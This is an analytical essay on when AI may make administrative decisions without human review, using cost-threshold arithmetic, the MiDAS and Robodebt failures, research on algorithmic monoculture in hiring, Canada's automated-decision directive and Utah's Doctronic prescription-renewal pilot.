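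A reviewer fixes as many errors as she introduces when $o = ec/(1-e)$, where $e$ is the AI's error rate, $c$ is the share of its errors she catches, and $o$ is the share of its correct decisions she wrongly overrides. Here that break-even value of $o$ is about 2.1%. For an AI that is wrong in only 1% of cases, it drops to 0.4%, so a reviewer who improves a mediocre system can make a good one worse. A manager can't detect this from the override rate, which is 2.95% for the helpful reviewer and 5.8% for the harmful one. A manager who treats frequent overrides as a sign of active supervision would prefer the harmful reviewer.

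However, the formula gives all errors equal weight. A reviewer who sees only proposed refusals can't create a wrongful refusal, because she can only turn refusals into approvals. In the earlier insurance example, 93 of the AI's 156 refusals were wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of them gets 37 patients their treatment. If she also wrongly overturns 4% of the 63 correct refusals, she approves two or three requests that don't qualify. Removing her would be hard to defend, even if she would be useless at checking approvals.

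Michigan's unemployment agency produced some real figures by accident. From October 2013 to August 2015 its software, MiDAS, looked for fraud in benefit claims and set the penalties. It applied fixed rules, so its record is history and can't show how accurate a modern AI would be. The agency later rechecked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

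| How the agency reached the finding | Findings rechecked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the investigators may have received the cases with better evidence of fraud. That would have produced a gap even if their review added nothing. Their 44% is also terrible. Still, the gap is wide enough that the loss of their review probably explains some of it.

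### Large numbers and rare problems

Suppose a national triage service handles a million contacts a year, and 1% of them are emergencies. Its AI recognises 99% of the emergencies and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Not an emergency | 99,000 | 891,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 108,900 | 891,100 | 1,000,000 |

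If the AI missed a hundred emergencies, nurses with the same error rates would also miss a hundred, so the total alone is a weak argument against the AI.

An AI that is more accurate than human staff can still harm more people if it decides cases that nobody used to decide. Cigna's PxDx reviewed claims that had previously been too cheap to review. In Michigan, fraud findings rose sharply after the state automated them, according to Michigan Public (2016). If an office's staff check 20,000 claims a year and get 8% wrong, they make 1,600 errors. An AI that checks a million claims and gets 5% wrong makes 50,000, so its mistakes affect about 30 times as many people.

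Rare problems also make most alarms false. In the table, only one alarm in 11 is a real emergency. A triage service can tolerate that, though it has to provide many extra appointments. Suppose instead that the million contacts are benefit claims and 1% are fraudulent. If each alarm sends the file to an investigator, 99,000 honest people wait a little longer and most never hear about it. If each alarm sends out a demand for money, ten of every 11 demands go to honest people. Even if engineers cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, half of the demands would still be wrong. Software that is accurate enough to choose whom to investigate can therefore be far too inaccurate to decide who is guilty.

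### How long a mistake runs

An AI that works well can get worse after an update or when people start filling in a form differently. If it makes 5,000 decisions a day and a fault adds two percentage points to its error rate, it will make 100 more wrong decisions a day. If the organisation takes 90 days to find the fault, 9,000 people will have received a wrong decision because of it, compared with 700 if it takes a week.

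In an office with 50 officials who each decide 100 cases a day, one official who picks up the same bad habit makes 180 extra mistakes in 90 days. The other 49 decide cases as before, unless the habit came from a memo sent to all 50.

The argument for letting AI decide is stronger than critics tend to admit, even with such a fault. An AI that normally gets 5% of cases wrong, and 7% with the fault, still makes fewer errors than staff who get 8% wrong. The fault would have to add more than three percentage points before the AI did worse than staff. Software also keeps records, so the organisation can find everyone the fault affected, whereas an official's bad habit can go unnoticed for a whole career. But extra errors rarely spread evenly. If all 9,000 fall on people whose payslips come in an unusual format, those people face an error rate far above 8%, and this does not show up in the office's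 overall figure.

Errors can go undetected for much longer than 90 days because people who are wrongly refused often don't complain, and nobody inside the organisation has a reason to look for an error that saves money. WISeR's contractors even earn money from refusals that nobody reverses.

The harm can also continue after the fault is found. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly accused people on welfare of owing money, faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. While the scheme was running, a tribunal repeatedly rejected the calculation behind the debts, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The 90-day period in the example should run until someone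 with the power to stop the system does so.

### When ten employers share one model

Suppose a qualified payroll clerk applies to ten employers, and each would wrongly reject her 20% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, there is a one in five chance that it misjudges her and they all reject her, and trying more of these employers doesn't help. She can expect two wrongful rejections either way, so comparing error rates would not reveal this difference.

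Economists and computer scientists call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that it can make employers worse off too. In their model, two firms each hire one person, one after the other. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one that both can buy. Under some plausible assumptions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two people they hire can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own rankings. This is because a second firm using the shared ranking hires the runner-up even if the ranking is wrong about that person, whereas its own ranking would give it a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

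The best real data come from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by a single vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. A model built for the position then compares their play with that of the employer's current staff to decide whether to recommend them. On average, 42% of applications were not recommended. The researchers treat these as rejections, since a position attracted about 2,400 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look beyond the recommended applicants. The company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so playing badly once can hurt someone's chances for most of a year.

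Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about one in 6,000. This comparison is rough because some positions are stricter than others, but the researchers allowed for that and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But to cut the risk of rejection everywhere to 0.1%, applicants would need to apply to 25 positions, compared with ten if the models judged independently.

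Some of these repeated rejections may be deserved, since ten good recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure how good the applicants were. For comparison, they used the invented applications that Kline and colleagues sent to large US companies, where rejections were spread across applicants about as chance would predict. This comparison is limited because Kline's team made its applicants about equally attractive, which gave the employers little to agree on. The pymetrics data show that the same people were repeatedly rejected, but not how many of them should have passed.

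Pooling results across positions can hide disparities in individual ones. Overall, Black applicants passed at 90% of the rate of white applicants, which is above the regulators' 80% threshold. But when the researchers checked each position separately, about 11% of positions put Black applicants at a marked disadvantage, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

The main reply comes from Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that a candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, even if every employer uses the same ranking. The first firm hires the top candidate, the second firm hires the next, and so on. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. With separate rankings, a candidate whom every firm ranks second may still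 be rejected by all of them, losing to a different favourite each time. For three candidates and two jobs, with all rankings equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out under both systems.

On this view, my clerk's one-in-five misfortune depends on the assumption that employers accept anyone above a fixed score. Employers with jobs to fill will lower the bar until they fill them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) supports this view with a mathematical limit on how much a hiring market can lose when firms act selfishly on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be "a grave risk to the overall welfare". Hedden and Raghavan accept one objection, that many different algorithms together contain more information than a single one that is no better than each of them. Combining them into one would recover that information, but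 Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical.

This is a good reply for hiring, though a market can fill every job and still leave out the same people for a long time. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to take into account new skills or a better work record, but the pymetrics models kept using the old game results.

The reply doesn't apply in most of the other fields. An insurer that wrongly refuses one patient's injection doesn't give it to another patient, and a tax credit that one cleaner loses doesn't go to another. Where people are entitled to something, a shared error adds to the number who go without. A patient who changes insurer after a wrongful refusal gains nothing if the new insurer uses the same software.

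Bommasani and colleagues warn that models from separate companies can reject the same people if they share training data or an underlying model, so buying from a different vendor may not help much. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while the results for sharing an underlying model were mixed.

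### Who has to prove what

Volume and slow detection mostly affect the number of errors. A change in who must prove the facts affects how much harm each error does, and it's the most likely reason an AI's mistake would be more than 1.6 times as harmful as an official's. An official who suspects that someone owes money normally has to check before demanding it, but when software sends the demand, the recipient has to find out whether they owe it.

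Like MiDAS, Robodebt used a fixed rule. It took the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office for a welfare recipient, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost his job, and truthfully declared no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaging gives him A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so he seems to have hidden A$13,000. The rule works only for people with steady pay, and The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that many workers' pay varies from one pay period to the next.

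He then had to disprove the debt or pay it, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Australia's royal commission on the scheme, quoted by Self-Employed Australia, criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of making people prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier, when nobody had told them to keep the evidence. Some couldn't respond because of illness, disability or distress. When someone gives up and pays a debt they don't owe, the agency records a successful recovery, so the burden of proof also hides the wrongful payments it causes.

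The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to The New Daily (2023). Counts of everyone affected range from 433,000, a minister's figure in the same article, to "more than 500,000" in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. She also reports that two mothers who took part in the court cases had sons who died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

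The first robodebt settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, before the class action's lawyers had seen evidence that later went to the royal commission. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement with A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The scheme's administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying people who want an individual assessment in mid-2028, about nine years after the debts stopped.

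The victims have had to prove their case again to be paid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required them to register by March 2026 or get nothing. About 125,000 did, little more than a quarter of the 450,000 people counted as affected in Garbutt-Young's report. The notice proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people from whom the government had taken money. People whose debts were never collected would get A$350 to A$1,000, but only with evidence that the debt had caused some other loss. Claims for psychiatric injury need a doctor's support. Administering the claims may cost up to A$60 million.

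Michigan made nearly the same mistake when it averaged quarterly wages across weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost her job appeared to have earned $400 in each of its 13 weeks, including those for which she claimed benefits. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 findings in which staff had played some part, and averaging had caused 72% of those errors, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

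People accused of fraud had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan Public reports that the state's auditor found many people had never been notified, and that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. As with insurers' overturn rates, the cases that reached an appeal may have been unusually strong. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had been resolved on appeal. When the agency rechecked the rest, which people had not contested, it reversed about 70% of them. The appeals therefore overstated the error rate, but most of the uncontested findings were wrong too.

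The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from an early review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final error rates were 85% for cases the computer decided alone and 44% for cases where an investigator was involved. The agency says most people whose cases were reversed had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat, so the wrong was in accusing and penalizing them.

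The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency set aside $20.8 million for refunds in 2017. According to Bridge Michigan, a separate lawsuit over the seizures began in 2015 and ended in a $20 million settlement, which the parties reached in October 2022 and a judge approved 15 months later. In July 2024, 377 people who might be entitled to a share still had to return a signed form to get it, according to the agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024).

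Both schemes could have been unfair without computers. Officials with calculators could have averaged people's wages, and Dutch officials demanded documents from parents without saying which documents they needed. But an official who had to phone an employer before accusing anyone could have handled only a few cases a day, and would soon have learned that the man on the building site had lost his job. Software removes that limit unless the organisation deliberately restores it.

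During the 2017 review, Michigan dropped any fraud finding that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown. Employers often didn't supply one, and the missing paperwork now counted in the claimant's favour.

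## Choosing which outcomes the AI may decide alone

Michigan worked out how to treat doubtful cases only after it had taken people's money. An organisation can work this out before it lets an AI make any decisions, and should do so separately for each outcome, because an AI that can safely approve claims may be dangerous if it can also refuse them.

Suppose a council makes one-off payments of £200 to people who have run out of money for food or heating. It can make the choice in four steps:

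1. List every outcome the system can produce, including those that nobody thinks of as decisions.
2. Put a price on each kind of mistake, for the claimant as well as the council.
3. Ask whether anyone can undo the mistake, and how often that happens in practice.
4. Set the probabilities at which the AI may act without a person.

The first three steps might give this list:

| Outcome | Cost if it is wrong | Can the council undo it? |
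|---|---|---|
| Pay | The council loses £200 | Rarely, because the claimant has spent it |
| Refuse | The claimant borrows, falls behind on rent or goes without heating | Only if she appeals |
| Ask for more documents | She waits, and may give up | Partly, by paying late |
| Close the claim because she didn't reply | The same as a refusal | Only if she applies again |

Councils could easily leave out the last two, and then the AI would have more power to refuse than anyone meant to give it.

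A wrongful refusal costs the claimant more than the £200 she didn't get. Say she loses £400 if the council corrects the mistake within a month, and £2,400 in loan interest, rent arrears and illness if it never does. If the council corrects one wrongful refusal in five, her average loss is £2,000. Some losses, such as a child taken from its parents, can't usefully be given a price, and a person should decide those cases regardless of the calculation.

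### The three-way rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is invalid, $a$ the cost of a wrongful grant, $b$ the cost of a wrongful refusal, and $r$ the cost of a review that always reaches the right answer. On average, granting the claim costs $pa$, refusing it costs $(1-p)b$ and reviewing it costs $r$. Granting is cheaper than reviewing when $pa < r$, and refusing is cheaper than reviewing when $(1-p)b < r$. Rearranging gives the rule:

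$$\text{grant if } p < \frac{r}{a}, \qquad \text{refuse if } p > 1 - \frac{r}{b}, \qquad \text{otherwise review}$$

With $a$ = £200, $b$ = £2,000 and $r$ = £20, the AI grants below 0.10, refuses above 0.99 and sends everything else to a person. Four claims show how this works:

| Chance that the claim is invalid | Cost of granting | Cost of refusing | Cost of reviewing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
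| 5% | £10 | £1,900 | £20 | Grant |
| 50% | £100 | £1,000 | £20 | Review |
| 95% | £190 | £100 | £20 | Review |
| 99.5% | £199 | £10 | £20 | Refuse |

The AI may grant a claim alone with nearly a one in ten chance of being wrong, but it may refuse one alone only if that chance is below one in a hundred. Offices are most likely to mishandle a claim that the AI is 95% sure should be refused, because it looks like an obvious refusal but the chance of error is still too high for the AI to refuse it alone.

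Rough cost estimates are good enough to set the thresholds. If a wrongful refusal cost £1,000 instead of £2,000, the upper threshold would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98. Correcting more wrongful refusals also lowers it slightly. If the council corrected four in five, the average wrongful refusal would cost £800 and the threshold would be 0.975. If a review costs more than about £182 ($ab/(a+b)$), no claim is worth reviewing, and the cheapest policy is to grant claims below 0.91 and refuse those above it.

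The idea goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out its simplest form, in which either kind of error carries a penalty of 1 and passing a case on carries a penalty of $c$. The software answers "yes" if the probability that "yes" is correct is above $1-c$, answers "no" if it is below $c$, and otherwise passes the case on. (Researchers call this "rejection", which doesn't mean refusing a claimant.) The software only needs to place the case on the correct side of each threshold, so it doesn't need an exact probability. With $c$ = 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes".

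*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of passing a case to a person vary from case to case. This is realistic, but it can disadvantage claimants who need a translator. If a claim in Polish needs a translator and costs £60 to review, the thresholds become 0.30 and 0.97. The AI then refuses a Polish claim that has a 98% chance of being invalid, but passes an English claim with the same chance to a person. The council should use the average review cost for everyone when it sets the refusal threshold.

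### Three ways to get the thresholds wrong

*The probabilities are not calibrated.* Suppose that only 95% of the claims the AI scores at 0.995 are invalid. Each automatic refusal then costs £100 on average instead of £10, so a £20 review would have been cheaper for the council. A similar error in low scores does much less damage. If 15% of the claims scored at 0.05 are invalid, each automatic grant costs £30 on average, only £10 more than a review.

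*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by expressing the best choice of cases to pass on in terms of the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. An office can't see that gap for a single claim, but it can try many pairs of thresholds on past claims whose right answer it knows and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. According to the 2018 paper, researchers have found that this works better than Chow's rule on real data. It still requires past claims that somebody judged correctly, and the council's own old refusals may not have been.

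Reviewers make mistakes, which the review formula in the previous section takes into account but the rule does not. If the council's reviewers pay 10% of the invalid claims they see and refuse 5% of the valid ones, a review costs £20 plus the average cost of those mistakes, and the thresholds move to 0.43 and 0.98. Most of the change is in the lower threshold. A claimant with a 70% chance of being entitled is better off with an automatic payment than with a reviewer who might wrongly turn her down.

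One response is to have the AI narrow reviewers' options so that they have fewer ways to make a mistake. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game about fighting wildfires, where an AI removed the less promising moves and players chose among the rest. Across 1,600 participants, players with this help scored about 30% higher than players without it, and slightly higher than the AI playing alone. Casework is very different from a wildfire game, but a council could still try a version in which the AI may remove "refuse" from the official's options but never "pay", because removing "pay" would mean the AI had refused the claim itself.

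*The organisation counts only its own losses.* This is the most serious of the three failures, because it can happen even when the arithmetic is correct. If one wrongly refused claimant in 20 appeals, and an appeal costs the council £400 to handle, a wrongful refusal costs the council £20 on average. With $b$ = £20, reviewing never pays, and the cheapest policy is to refuse every claim with more than a 9% chance of being invalid. The AI would turn away people who are 90% likely to be entitled to the money. This calculation also leaves out the £200 the council keeps when it refuses a valid claim. With that included, the council gains about £180 on average from each wrongful refusal, and would do best financially by refusing everyone.

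No council would adopt that policy openly, but a manager who sets a threshold by looking only at the budget is moving towards it. Anyone judging an existing system can use its threshold to work out what cost the organisation is assigning to a wrongful refusal. If the AI refuses alone when the probability that refusal is correct reaches 0.80, and a review costs £20, that cost is £100, and the organisation should have to defend the figure.

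### What affected people say they would accept

Accuracy alone can't determine how much each kind of error should count. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) shows that a more accurate algorithm can leave a person worse off, depending on how she values each kind of error. For example, a claimant gains nothing from an upgrade that only prevents claims from being wrongly granted.

The best evidence on how people value errors comes from *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, in which Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and the UK about faster benefit decisions that came with more wrongful refusals. In the first US study, officials took eight weeks to decide. An AI was one to six weeks faster, but its rate of wrongful refusals was 5 to 30 percentage points higher. For each week saved, Americans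 would accept a 2.4-point higher rate of wrongful refusals. Britons answering about Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, would accept 5 points, starting from a four-week wait.

Within these averages, people who claimed benefits were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by about six points on a 100-point scale in both countries. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be, and in the UK they did so even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly. In a third study, where Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, claimants cared about wrongful refusals roughly as much as everyone else but gave speed only about half the weight. A council that consults its residents, or its own managers, will therefore probably give speed more weight than claimants do.

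Telling British participants that rejected claimants could appeal to a person made no significant difference to the trade-offs they accepted, although they believed this. When the AI was as fast and accurate as officials, participants still slightly preferred the officials.

The answers are hypothetical and partly old. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan's preprint, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), records that the first two surveys took place in February and September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, ran a more recent survey of 777 Americans between April and August 2025. The table shows the share who found each kind of decision-maker at least somewhat acceptable:

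| Decision | Person decides | Automated system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage rates | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance premiums | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% |

In insurance, the difference was not statistically significant, mainly because people had such a low opinion of the human alternative. When participants had to trade accuracy against equal treatment, 68% to 80% chose accuracy. However, the biased system in that question favoured brunettes, and people might answer differently about race or disability. Neither survey covered an AI that is allowed to approve people but not refuse them.

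The surveys can still help to set thresholds. If a wrongful refusal costs £2,000, accepting 2.4 more of them per 100 people to get decisions a week sooner implies that a week's wait costs each entitled person about £48. If a review takes a week, adding the cost of that wait to the £20 cost of the review raises the lower threshold from 0.10 to 0.27, or to about 0.20 if the council halves the £48, as claimants' answers suggest it should. The upper threshold stays at 0.99, so delay is a reason to let the AI approve more claims but almost no reason to let it refuse more.

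### Why so many systems may only approve

The same arithmetic explains why approve-only automation is common. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, 700 score below 0.10, with an average of 0.03, and only ten score above 0.99, with an average of 0.995. Letting the AI grant the 700 saves £14,000 in reviews and costs £4,200 in wrongful payments, a gain of £9,800. Letting it refuse the ten gains £100, but if those claims in fact have a 95% chance of being invalid, the council loses £800. An organisation gives up very little by leaving refusals to people, and it avoids the errors that are most likely to end in court. In some US states, the law requires insurers to leave medical refusals to clinicians.

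The case for letting the AI approve but not refuse alone depends on wrongful refusals doing more harm than wrongful approvals. With a licence to drive a lorry, a wrongful grant might cost £50,000 in deaths and injuries and a wrongful refusal £1,000. If a human review costs £100, the AI may grant a licence alone only when the probability that the applicant is unsafe is below 0.002, but may refuse one when it is above 0.90, so approvals would be the wrong decisions to leave to it. In triage, the worse mistake is to send a sick patient home, so the software might move people up the queue by itself while clinicians decide who can leave it.

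In hiring, by contrast, people often review only the applicants the AI ranks highest, as in the earlier case of the applicants below page one. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, objects to this and says that human involvement in hiring must cover every candidate, "not just those who score highly".

Even where the costs favour approve-only automation, there are three good objections to it. The first is that people whom the AI doesn't approve may wait longer than before. Suppose a council receives 700 simple claims and 300 doubtful ones a month, and an official needs five minutes for a simple claim and 30 for a doubtful one. The total is 12,500 minutes of work, and automating the simple claims saves 28% of it. If the council cuts staff by 70% because software now handles 70% of claims, the remaining officials have 3,750 minutes for the 9,000 minutes of work that the doubtful claims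 need. More than half of the referred claimants are still waiting when the next month's claims arrive.

Another risk is that a referral can look like an accusation, as it might in Canada's visa triage. Under the three-way rule, reviewers get claims with a 12% chance of being invalid together with claims with a 98% chance. The risk is greater if the software looks for fraud. The German science news service idw describes a city whose benefit-screening system gave people no effective way to contest being under suspicion. The city suspended the system after campaigners, lawyers and researchers criticised it. A council can reduce the risk by hiding the scores from reviewers and giving them some ordinary claims too.

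The third objection is that wrongful grants can multiply. The 3% average comes from claims that people made when an official might read them. Once people learn which claims are paid automatically, some will copy them. If 150 invented claims joined the 700, a fifth of the automatic payments would be wrong. The council would then lose an average of £40 per automatic payment, twice the price of a review. It would find out only if someone checked a random sample of approvals.

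None of these objections supports letting the AI refuse. The first two are reasons for the council to keep enough reviewers and hide the score from them, and the third is a reason to spend some of the savings on checks.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government scores the whole system instead of assigning a value to each outcome. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied since 2019 to software that makes or assists decisions about people and businesses. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists résumé screeners and fraud scores among the systems the directive covers. The directive doesn't cover tax because it doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency. It also exempts software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

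A department scores its system with an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry 55 of these and questions about effects on people, including how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them, carry 52. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage, gives one of four levels. In the April 2023 version of the directive, the main requirements were:

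| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Usual effects | Reversible and brief | Probably reversible, short-term | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible, perpetual |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Explanation | General, on a website | To each person denied | To each person denied | To each person denied |
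| Outside experts who review it | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the proposal for that review, proposed keeping the split between Levels II and III and adding a duty to record complaints and human overrides and use them to fix problems. The questionnaire's page, dated May 2026, confirms that human involvement still increases with the level, but departments should check the details in the current text.

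The scoring has two odd effects. A system with 90 risk points out of 169 scores 53% and falls in Level III. If the department has enough safeguards to earn the deduction, the score drops to 45%, which is Level II, and an official no longer has to make the final decision. Safeguards deserve some credit, but data protection and a consultation don't replace someone who reads the file. Also, under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never checked whether its mistakes can be reversed may therefore get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found that they can't.

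The bigger difference from the three-way rule is that each level covers both approvals and refusals. At Level III, an official must make the final decision even on the easiest approvals. At Level II, the system may refuse people by itself if it gives them reasons. The council in the example would want the system to grant the easiest approvals by itself but not to refuse anyone by itself.

The directive is more open because departments must publish the completed questionnaire, so a refused applicant or a journalist can read what officials assumed about the harm. A council would normally not publish the £2,000 figure it assigns to a wrongful refusal, so the people who might dispute it would never see it.

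## Testing before and after the reviewer is removed

An AI can safely decide alone only if its probabilities are good, and nobody knows how good they are until it has worked on real cases. An organisation can find out in stages:

1. *Past cases.* The AI decides old cases, and staff compare its answers with what people decided and, where they can, with what happened next.
2. *Shadow running.* The AI decides new cases without effect while staff decide them as usual.
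3. *Approval of every case.* The AI proposes an outcome, which takes effect only if a person agrees.
4. *Review afterwards.* The AI's outcome takes effect at once, and a person checks every case within days.
5. *Sampling.* A person checks only some of the cases.

Replacing approval with later review needs the strongest evidence, because the reviewer can no longer stop a mistake before it takes effect. A doctor who first sees a prescription a week after it reaches the pharmacy, for example, can only phone a patient who is already taking the tablets.

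Utah has published unusually detailed records of such a handover. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and the state's licensing division can suspend a rule for one company, for up to 12 months at a time, so the company can test a product under supervision. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI have agreements to renew existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health has one to write new prescriptions for acne.

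### Doctronic's renewals

A patient who wants to renew a prescription proves her identity to Doctronic and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts' records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent lab tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

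The design resembles approve-only automation, which protects patients less here than in insurance because the dangerous mistake is approving a renewal that a careful doctor would have stopped.

The drug list is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, though it is titled a draft. The list has 192 entries, including blood pressure tablets, statins, metformin for diabetes, antidepressants, contraceptive pills, asthma inhalers and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also includes melatonin and vitamin E, which Americans can buy without a prescription. The office has since removed two drugs, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills).

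For its evidence from past cases, Doctronic compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the first-choice diagnoses in 81%. Doctronic's two founders were among the researchers. Urgent care is also a poor test for prescription renewals, where the main question is usually whether anything has changed since the last check-up.

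The agreement then goes straight to human approval, without shadow running. If patients' own doctors had decided renewals as usual while the AI decided them in parallel, the state could have compared their decisions before either influenced the other.

For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor reviews each prescription renewal by Doctronic's AI before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews the renewals afterwards. Doctors then check 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with the AI, but the terms don't set a minimum rate.

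The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who agreed 69% of the time that this was necessary. For every 1,000 requests, that comes to:

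| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI passed the patient to a doctor | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Doctors therefore agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions. They considered the 87 referrals overcautious. They wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the 65 renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

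A second doctor then looked at those 65 cases, and the state reported that at least one of the two doctors had approved 97% of the recommended renewals. But the second doctor saw only the cases the first had doubted, so this procedure could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer check would also have given the second doctor some of the other 655 cases.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought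 typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

### The medical board's call for a halt

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that without that chance patients may stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years.

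The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care. That was a good answer to the fear of immediate harm, but it doesn't justify the later phases, whose purpose is to remove that doctor.

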